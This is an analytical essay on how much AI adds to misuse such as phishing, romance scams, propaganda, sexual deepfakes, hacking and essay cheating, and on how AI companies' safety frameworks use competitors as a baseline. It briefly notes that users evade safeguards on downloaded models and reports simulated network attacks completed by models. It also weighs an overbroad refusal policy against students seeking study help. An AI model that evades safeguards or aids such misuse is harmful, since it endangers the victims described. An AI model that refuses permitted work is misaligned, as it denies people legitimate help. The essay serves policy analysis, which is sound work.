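AI therefore saves the most when each victim needs a different message. Heiding and colleagues note that the expert email worked for a small group with similar interests and probably wouldn't work for a large, varied one. They counted 15 minutes per recipient for generic phishing, which made it unprofitable in every case they considered. In practice, a criminal can send one generic email to thousands of people, and the number of attacks suggests that many criminals find this worthwhile.

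If so, AI could increase harm even if criminals sent no more emails. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 generic emails and 12% of recipients click. Switching to personal messages with a 54% click rate would raise the number of clicks from 120 to 540. Real click rates would be lower, since spam filters stop many messages and people who signed up for a study were expecting emails from strangers.

Personal details don't always help, either. *Engineered Persuasion* describes the evidence on AI's persuasiveness as mixed and notes that a wrong or unusual detail can expose the fraud. Automated personalisation also isn't entirely new. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Seymour and Tully built a system in 2018 that wrote messages based on people's social media posts, and 30% to 66% of recipients clicked. A baseline without chatbots should include tools like this,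 though few criminals may have had the skill to build one.

Spam filters and suspicious recipients catch most phishing. At the university Bethany and colleagues studied, filters detected 18,693 attempts in 60 days and missed 934. Bad spelling used to be a warning sign, but *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, reports that AI can help messages evade detection by removing obvious mistakes.

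AI can also help defenders. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 genuine ones, although 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare.

### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. People trafficked by criminal gangs and held in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia do much of the work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

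Most of the work doesn't need much skill. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them, following scripts. Senior staff took over to ask for large sums. A gang could train a new worker quickly, and a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200.

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish messages, draft replies and translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. But the insiders knew of no operation that had handed whole conversations over to AI. They said this was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than pay-per-use AI.

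AI may already be good enough to do the chatting in scams. In an experiment, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (about 46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The experiment is reasonable evidence that AI can keep up the deception for a week, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI is more than twice as persuasive as a scammer.

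Cheaper conversations could also change who gets scammed. Scammers currently drop people who seem poor or sceptical, because each relationship takes weeks of work. If that work cost almost nothing, scammers would find smaller sums worth pursuing, much as a free chatbot attracts students who would not have paid $255 for an essay.

The estimate also depends on which harms it includes. If AI replaced the trafficked workers and the gangs stole the same amount from the same victims, the marginal uplift measured in stolen money would be zero. But far fewer people would be in forced labour, so total harm could fall.

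Scammers already run little risk. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of them. A gang that replaced its workers with software would also have no crowded compound for police to raid. Automatic safety filters are unlikely to make up for this, because the messages look like ordinary friendly chat. The three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested detected none of the scam conversations.

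### Propaganda

Propagandists have long paid people to pose as ordinary users on social media. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) collected pay and output figures from news reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022. The writers earned roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, or 44 cents on average, while an AI-written post cost about one cent at 2023 prices.

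If setting up an AI system costs $10,000 and each post then saves 43 cents, the system pays for itself after about 23,000 posts. A person writing 20 posts an hour would need about 145 eight-hour days to write that many.

In 2023, Musser expected most propagandists to have a person check the AI's drafts. This is cheaper than writing by hand if:

(w/(αL) + c)/p < w/L

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and c is the AI's cost per draft. α is how many times faster checking a draft is than writing a post, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. If checking is five times as fast as writing and half the drafts are usable, a post costs about 20 cents, compared with 44 cents when a person writes it. If only a quarter are usable, a post costs about 39 cents, so using AI saves only about 5 cents.

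Musser concluded that AI would save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable, and that a very reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so more of their drafts are presumably usable. In this example, the time people spend checking drafts accounts for about 90% of the cost, so further cuts in the price of AI would save little, and posting drafts unchecked would save more.

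The largest uncertainty is the cost of getting people to see the posts, which Musser left out. If running fake accounts and replacing banned ones cost $2 per post, cutting the writing cost from 44 cents to one cent would lower the total from $2.44 to $2.01, and the same budget would pay for only about 21% more posts. If distribution were free, the same budget would pay for 44 times as many.

AI could also lower distribution costs by making propaganda harder to detect. Human propagandists often save time by posting the same text repeatedly, which helps investigators connect their accounts. AI can word every post differently at almost no extra cost. Musser's cost comparison doesn't include this advantage, so it may understate how much propagandists gain.

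To estimate how many more people would believe the propaganda, researchers would need to compare the audience and influence of real operations before and after they adopted AI. Social media companies hold much of the data for this comparison. Without it, Musser's model is best read as an estimate of how much propagandists could save on writing in 2023.

### Fake sexual images

People were editing photographs into fake sexual images long before AI image generators. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two cases, including this one, and judged that open image models still added considerable marginal risk here.

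Their main reason was that AI removed the need for skill. Making a convincing fake used to require knowing how to use software such as Photoshop. Once somebody has adapted an open model to produce sexual images of a particular person, people without that skill can make them much more easily. Companies that run image models on their own servers can block these requests, but users can easily get around restrictions on a model they have downloaded.

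Kapoor and colleagues also had evidence of actual harm. People had used open models to make vast numbers of these images, and several incidents had clearly hurt the victims. Those responsible were typically individuals or online groups, who targeted celebrities and people they knew.

These users resemble the student who would never have ordered an essay. They could have learned to edit photographs or asked someone else to do it, but they might not have. Asking meant telling another person about the plan, which presumably deterred some people. With a model on their own computer, they can make the images without telling anyone.

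Older AI tools are another possible baseline besides Photoshop. By 2020, people had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with a bot that used an older kind of AI on the messaging app Telegram. Some people who now use newer models would otherwise have used tools like this, so the newer models' uplift is smaller against a 2020 baseline than against photo editing alone. Kapoor and colleagues didn't estimate how many images people would otherwise have made with such tools, so "considerable" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

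Nonconsensual sexual images are usually detected only after they have spread, which is too late to prevent the harm. Social media companies can then remove them, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several companies. Removal works equally well for edited photographs and AI images, but people can move to encrypted or anonymous channels. Withdrawing the AI models is impractical because many can run on an ordinary laptop or phone.

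### Finding flaws in software

Kapoor and colleagues also examined the automated search for software flaws that attackers can exploit. They judged that open models added little risk, because hackers had already been using automated tools for years. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

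In making this judgement, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their access to better tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. They treated other uses of AI in hacking, such as writing malicious software, as separate risks that needed their own assessments.

AI has since become far more capable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed fewer than two steps on average, though it had a smaller computing budget than later models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

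The 2024 judgement therefore no longer reflects what AI can do. The argument about defenders may still hold for organisations that find and fix their flaws quickly, but many don't.

### More attacks, few new methods

More attacks can do more damage even when the methods stay the same. Bethany and colleagues cite a report that phishing attacks became more common after ChatGPT's release, but that the tactics and types of attack didn't change. At the university they studied, phishing incidents rose by about 15%, from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023, and they suspect that AI may be to blame.

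A much larger increase could also involve only familiar methods. Suppose 1,000 criminals who each attacked one company a month now attack ten, with the same methods and success rate. They would have ten times as many victims, even though a list of their methods would include nothing new.

AI may not explain much of the university's increase. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT wasn't available for most of that period. Better detection could also have raised the university's count.

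Criminals already had plenty of human help before AI. Some hackers specialise in breaking into networks and selling the stolen logins. Some ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment to unlock them, split the work of an attack between several people. AI could reduce the need to find and pay these specialists.

### Modelling the number of attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, offers a way to measure the change in volume. The researchers define volume uplift as a ratio:

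volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts each with AI) / (attackers without AI × attempts each without AI)

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. AI attracts another 50 groups and lets every group make 30 attempts, for a total of 4,500. The volume uplift is 2.25. If the success rate also rises from 10% to 12%, successful attacks increase from 200 to 540, which is 2.7 times as many.

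They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of their nine scenarios, which range from simple phishing to government espionage. Phishing had the largest increase in harm, and phishing and data breaches had the largest volume uplift. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change, partly because more attempts also attract more police attention.

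The estimates for a world without AI are one of the model's weakest inputs. Attackers don't publish their failures or costs, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The formula also doesn't work for an attack that nobody attempted before, because it would divide by zero.

The estimates of AI's effect may be even less reliable. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from an AI model answering as five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the imaginary ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

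The experts and the AI model based their estimates on how well AI did in two sets of hacking tests. Neither set measures how well AI deceives people, although phishing had the largest estimated increase in harm. The researchers left out any improvement in defences and assumed that attackers could get around all the AI's safeguards. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### New attackers who usually fail

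Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview if anyone could use it over the internet. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of attacks by the success rate and the average damage. Their results show how beginners can add harm even when they nearly always fail.

Some hackers break into well-defended organisations through software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Anterola and colleagues assume that skilled hackers already make 2,500 such attempts a year, that 20% succeed, and that each success does $50 million of damage. In their model, AI then attracts beginners, who make another 125 attempts and succeed in only 1% of them.

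| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing attackers | 2,500 | 20% | 500 | $25 billion |
| New attackers | 125 | 1% | 1.25 | $62.5 million |
| Total | 2,625 | 19.1% | 501.25 | $25.06 billion |

The average success rate falls, but the damage rises by $62.5 million.

Across all ten kinds of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion of damage a year to a baseline of $500 billion. About 73% of the increase comes from easier, common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware attacks on small businesses.

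The $67.9 billion includes only the additional attacks. For the more common crimes, Anterola and colleagues give the additional attacks a higher success rate than existing ones, but they don't apply that rate to existing attackers, who could use the same AI. For phishing, AI adds 16 million attempts to the existing 80 million, and 12% of the new ones succeed, compared with 10% before. At $10,000 each, the new successes cost $19.2 billion. If existing attackers also reached 12%, losses would rise by another $16 billion. Doing the same for every kind of attack where the new rate is higher would raise the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

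The estimate could also be too high, because it leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. If AI-based defences prevented three-quarters of the extra damage from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. The $500 billion baseline could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to the baseline, so the large share from common crimes is an assumption rather than a finding. They took the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from the ten simulated attacks, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages of such an attack gives only 8.4%.

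Anterola and colleagues also guess at the number of additional attacks, assuming that AI adds between 2% and 20%, depending on the kind of attack. They warn that automated attacks could make this range far too low.

### Comparing the five kinds of misuse

For essays and fake sexual images, AI's main effect is probably to attract people who wouldn't have used a human supplier. Fraudsters, propagandists and hackers often intended to act anyway, so more of the added harm may come from each of them doing more.

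| Misuse | Human suppliers | Price and scale without AI | Skill needed | How people catch it | Main change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Essay mills and freelancers | $11 to $320 for 2,000 words; about 1% of assignments | Almost none for buyers | Markers' suspicions | More students cheat, and more often |
| Fraud | Hired writers and trafficked workers | $3 to $19 of labour per researched email; generic emails cost almost nothing | Fluent writing, or a script | Spam filters and wary recipients | Personal messages become cheap |
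| Propaganda | Paid social media writers | 6 cents to $1.91 a post; 5 to 25 posts an hour | Fluent writing | Repeated text | Posts become cheaper and more varied; effect on readers uncertain |
| Sexual images | People who can edit photographs | Hours of editing; one early AI bot made over 100,000 images | Photo editing | Reports after images spread | Beginners can make them alone |
| Cyberattacks | Specialist hackers and sellers of stolen logins | Costs mostly secret; perhaps $500 billion of damage a year | From very little to expert | Security software and staff | Probably more attacks, mostly of familiar kinds |

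## Where comparison with a baseline misleads

An AI company can correctly estimate how much its model adds to misuse and still make a bad decision. Suppose its new model would add almost nothing to the amount of phishing, because criminals already use other models that write emails just as well. The existing amount may still be too high, and if ten companies each release a model because it adds almost nothing on its own, the ten models together may add a lot.

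### A baseline that keeps rising

A post-AI baseline rises whenever a release makes misuse more common. Suppose a university receives 1,000 dishonest assignments a year. Ten chatbots then come out one after another, and each raises the current number by 5%. The first adds 50 assignments a year and the tenth adds about 78. After all ten, the university receives about 1,629 a year, 63% more than before the first release.

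If each company only has to keep its own increase below 10% of the current total, all ten chatbots pass. If the companies had to keep the total within 10% of the original 1,000, only the first would pass, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. Alaga and Chen describe this danger in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, where each model looks safe compared with the last one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A baseline of hired writers can rise too, since essay mills now use AI.

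A company could also get a risky model past such a limit by releasing it in stages, as David Scott Krueger points out in *Marginal risk is BS*, a 2026 LessWrong post. A single chatbot that added 63% to the risk would fail a 10% limit, but ten updates that added 5% each would pass and add the same total. Krueger mentions limiting how fast a developer can add risk, but hasn't seen anyone propose it. That limit would have to cover all developers together, because ten companies that each add 1% in a month raise the total by about 10%.

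The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns that comparing every model with the same past year could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others release models with weaker safeguards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if cheating fell because universities brought back supervised exams, comparing it with 2022 levels would make a chatbot look less harmful than it is.

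A company can avoid some of these problems by giving both figures. The maker of the tenth chatbot would report 78 more dishonest assignments than before its release, and 629 more than before any of the ten was released. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but no single company has the information needed to add up that risk.

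### A small increase in an intolerable total

Many older industries limit total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable in Britain's nuclear industry, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

The size of an increase in risk isn't enough to decide whether the increase is acceptable. Suppose a plant has a risk of one in 5,000, which is twice the limit. A change that raised this risk by 1% would add only one in 500,000, but the plant would still be over the limit. At a plant with a risk of one in 100 million, a change could make the risk ten times higher and still leave it broadly acceptable.

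If one in five take-home essays on a nursing course is dishonest and a new chatbot adds one more in every thousand, withdrawing that chatbot would barely help. The course still shouldn't qualify nurses based on take-home essays, because many would be dishonest even without the chatbot.

Some regulators do use comparisons. Williams and colleagues, of the research organisation GovAI, describe a European transport rule that a new system, such as a train, must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. This works reasonably well if the existing systems are safe enough, but AI companies have no assurance that this is true of each other's models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

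### When every supplier has the same excuse

A supplier's marginal contribution can be zero even when the suppliers together cause all the harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, any two of which would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could correctly say that the worker would have become ill even without its mine, because exposure at the other four was enough. At least four of the five companies would have had to protect the worker to prevent the illness.

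Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Some legal systems drop that test when several parties contribute to the same harm, so some courts would hold each company liable even if the harm would have happened without it.

Similarly, companies can each correctly report a small uplift even when their chatbots together add a lot of cheating. At the invented university, one more chatbot added only 10 cheats when competitors' chatbots were already available. If five companies each correctly report an uplift of 10, their figures total 50, but chatbots as a whole added 750 cheats. No company's figure includes the other 700, because each of those students could have used another chatbot.

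A company deciding alone can still use 10, but a government that can set rules for all five companies should use 750. The distinction is less clear when companies influence one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against counting the risk from competitors' expected models in the baseline, since every company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Tools that people use together

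Comparing a new tool with an old one can miss what people could do with both. Suppose an assignment passes only if the calculations and the written discussion are both good. One chatbot gets the calculations right 90% of the time and writes a good discussion 20% of the time. Another chatbot has these rates reversed. Either chatbot alone produces a passing assignment 18% of the time (90% × 20%). A student who uses each chatbot for the part it does better passes 81% of the time (90% × 90%).

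The newer chatbot adds 63 percentage points to the success rate of a student who already has the older one. But an assessor who compared the two chatbots would find the same success rate for both and conclude that the newer one adds nothing.

Williams and colleagues cite work by Jones and co-authors on how people can misuse combinations of models that are safe individually. People can also combine AI with hired help, as students do when they pay somebody to rewrite a chatbot's draft. To measure what a new model adds to such combinations, researchers would have to give one group everything already available and another group the same plus the new model. Testing this thoroughly is expensive, since ten tools make 45 possible pairs.

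### When the baseline is high because nobody enforces the rules

At the invented university, the chatbot's uplift was about 814 if 2% of students had been buying work, and about 557 if 8% had. The chatbot therefore looks less harmful at a university that let essay mills flourish, even though that university has more cheating in total.

The university could still act against the essay mills it has neglected, but chatbots can make that less effective. If it drove the mills away now, many of their customers would switch to a free chatbot instead of doing their own work. A comparison with last year's cheating misses this effect because it assumes those customers would have kept cheating anyway.

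An assessor could calculate the chatbot's uplift twice, once with current enforcement against essay mills and once with enforcement that the university could realistically afford. Assuming perfect enforcement would be wrong, because it removes the mills from the baseline. If nobody was going to act against them, the assessor would attribute cheating to the chatbot that would have happened anyway.

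Whether anyone approved the existing risk also matters. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes use marginal reasoning in biosecurity, arguing that one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. Those laboratories are strictly regulated. Because essay mills and phishing gangs aren't, their activity doesn't show how much harm society has decided to accept.

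### New victims and offenders behind an unchanged average

Even when total harm stays the same, AI may change who causes it or who suffers from it. Suppose people used to make fake sexual images of 100 celebrities each year, and with AI they make images of 60 celebrities and 40 private individuals. There are still 100 victims, but 40 of them would otherwise have been left alone, and they probably have less money for lawyers and less influence over social media companies than celebrities do.

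Cheating can move between groups in the same way. If 100 business students stop buying essays and 100 nursing students start using chatbots to write theirs, the university's cheating rate stays the same, but the danger to patients might increase.

A total is still useful for deciding whether a technology increases harm overall. An assessor can calculate it by adding the increases in some groups and subtracting the decreases in others, although the estimates for small groups are less reliable.

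### When a competitor's model leaves misuse unchanged

Some AI companies argue that they can relax a safeguard if a competitor already offers the same help without it. For the total amount of misuse to stay the same, Williams and colleagues say, at least three conditions would have to hold, even if the two models are equally capable:

- Misusers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
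- They gain nothing by using both models.

They question whether people would know about a competitor's model and could easily switch to it, and they think it unlikely that people would gain nothing from using both. For example, the competitor's model may be obscure, so a terrorist might use a less capable model because it is better known. If the company behind the better-known model relaxed its safeguards, the terrorist would be more likely to succeed.

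Students knew about essay mills, and most could have found one, but switching to one was not easy. They would have had to pay, wait and trust a stranger, and only a few percent used one.

Switching between chatbots takes about a minute. Suppose one company's chatbot refuses to write essays and a competitor's agrees, and 1,000 students would cheat with the first if it stopped refusing. If 95% of them know about the competitor and 90% of those already use it to cheat, 855 are already cheating, so removing the safeguard adds the other 145. The company would be mostly right to argue that its safeguard prevents little cheating, though less so if the only alternative were a model that students had to install on their own computers.

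Using two chatbots can still help a student cheat. If the first writes an essay that sounds like AI, the student can ask the second to rewrite it. More students might then avoid detection, even if no more of them cheat.

The argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more users mean more people at risk, whatever other chatbots do.

A company also can't easily check whether a competitor's model is as capable as its own and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections although it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the danger threshold that required them. A company this uncertain about its own model will know even less about a competitor's, and may not be able to see all of that model's safeguards. Commercial pressure could also encourage the company to resolve the uncertainty in its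 own favour.

### How AI companies use competitors as a baseline

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks explaining how they planned to manage severe risks from their AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Meta's framework at the time came closest to the mining companies' excuse. It classed a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means neither of two models would count as critical if each could enable the same attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft compared its models with tools already available, including open models. Amazon looked for a material gain over public research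 and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

The 2026 frameworks from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use fixed or pre-AI baselines to define some of the abilities that call for extra protection.

| Company | Example of a dangerous ability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doing work on new chemical or biological weapons that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
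| Google | Helping people with low to medium resources in ways that add severe expected harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | No generative AI |
| OpenAI | Giving people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known chemical or biological threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |

Anthropic's definition is unusual because it explicitly compares AI with hiring a person. Anthropic also recognises that the person would be very hard to recruit.

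These baselines don't rise with each release. But once a model has one of these abilities, all three companies have ways to take competitors into account when deciding how to respond.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) says that releasing a Google model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. In early 2025, Google had said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on other companies doing the same. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the option of using weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with less security.

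In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this policy.

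Requiring a company to stay more protective than a competitor may not prevent its safeguards from getting weaker. If the competitor's safeguards blocked 50% of misuse, a company that used to block 90% could drop to 51%. If another competitor then blocked only 30%, the company could drop to 31%. The requirement not to increase overall risk is much stronger, provided the company applies it to the combined effect of all its adjustments and can measure that effect.

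OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The company said at the time that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the competitor clause presumably still applied.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023, it planned to loosen its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

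Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the stricter measures alone, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to maintain at least its current protections against AI help with known chemical and biological weapons.

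The new policy also makes marginal reasoning more visible. If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little, it must explain how they compare with competitors' models, how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

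Comparison with competitors can also make Anthropic stricter. Anthropic promises that if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic writes that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers didn't make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that admitting constraints is better than leaving promises in place that the company won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The baseline would then rise in a new way, because companies would be copying each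 other's weaker policies as well as pointing to each other's models.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Krueger's post goes further than most of this criticism and rejects marginal risk as a standard for AI policy. Suppose a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Krueger argues that finding an equally careless laboratory nearby wouldn't make the risk acceptable, and that developers should cooperate to avoid building unacceptably dangerous AI.

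The example is a better argument against careless calculation than against marginal risk itself. One laboratory alone creates a 1% risk each month. If the two laboratories' risks are independent, adding the second raises the total to 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first. A correct calculation of marginal risk would therefore give a strong reason to close the second laboratory.

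Krueger also argues that, with only three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should still be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk of extinction is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds only three percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

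Krueger accepted that the original estimate was too simple, but replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third developer would add about a third of the total risk.

The counterexample corrects Krueger's arithmetic but strengthens the broader objection. Each of the three developers could say that leaving would reduce the risk by only three percentage points, even though together they create an 89% chance of extinction. The commenter agreed that the scenario was terrible and noted that the calculation ignores possible coordination.

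Another reply was that nobody justifies building advanced AI by pointing to low marginal risk, because developers believe they are improving the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that the criticism was about the role of marginal risk in institutions, regardless of individuals' motives. Anthropic's policy partly supports both views. It includes a formal procedure for going ahead partly because marginal risk is low, but it also requires the company to explain the benefits.

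### Why companies and governments still need a baseline

Replacing marginal risk with absolute risk would require measuring absolute risk, which is often much harder. Chen and colleagues point out that even for long-established systems, true outcomes may be unknown or too expensive to discover, and people may consider them safe only by convention.

A survey that undercounts cheats can still correctly measure the proportional change in cheating, but only if it misses the same proportion of cheats each time. Suppose it always misses half of them, and the share of people who admit cheating rises from 2% to 4%. The actual share rose from 4% to 8%, so the survey gets both levels wrong but correctly shows that cheating doubled.

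Comparison also helps companies avoid safeguards whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits. Suppose a chatbot refuses every request that looks like homework. If other chatbots will answer, the refusals might prevent only 10 students from cheating while inconveniencing 5,000 who want help studying. The company could probably reduce harm more by spending the same money on a risk that its competitors don't share. But Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so strict safeguards don't always put a company at a disadvantage.

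Without a baseline, we would also blame AI for harm that was already happening before it. The invented university might attribute all 2,100 of its cheats to AI, but if it removed every chatbot, it would still have about 1,350 the following year.
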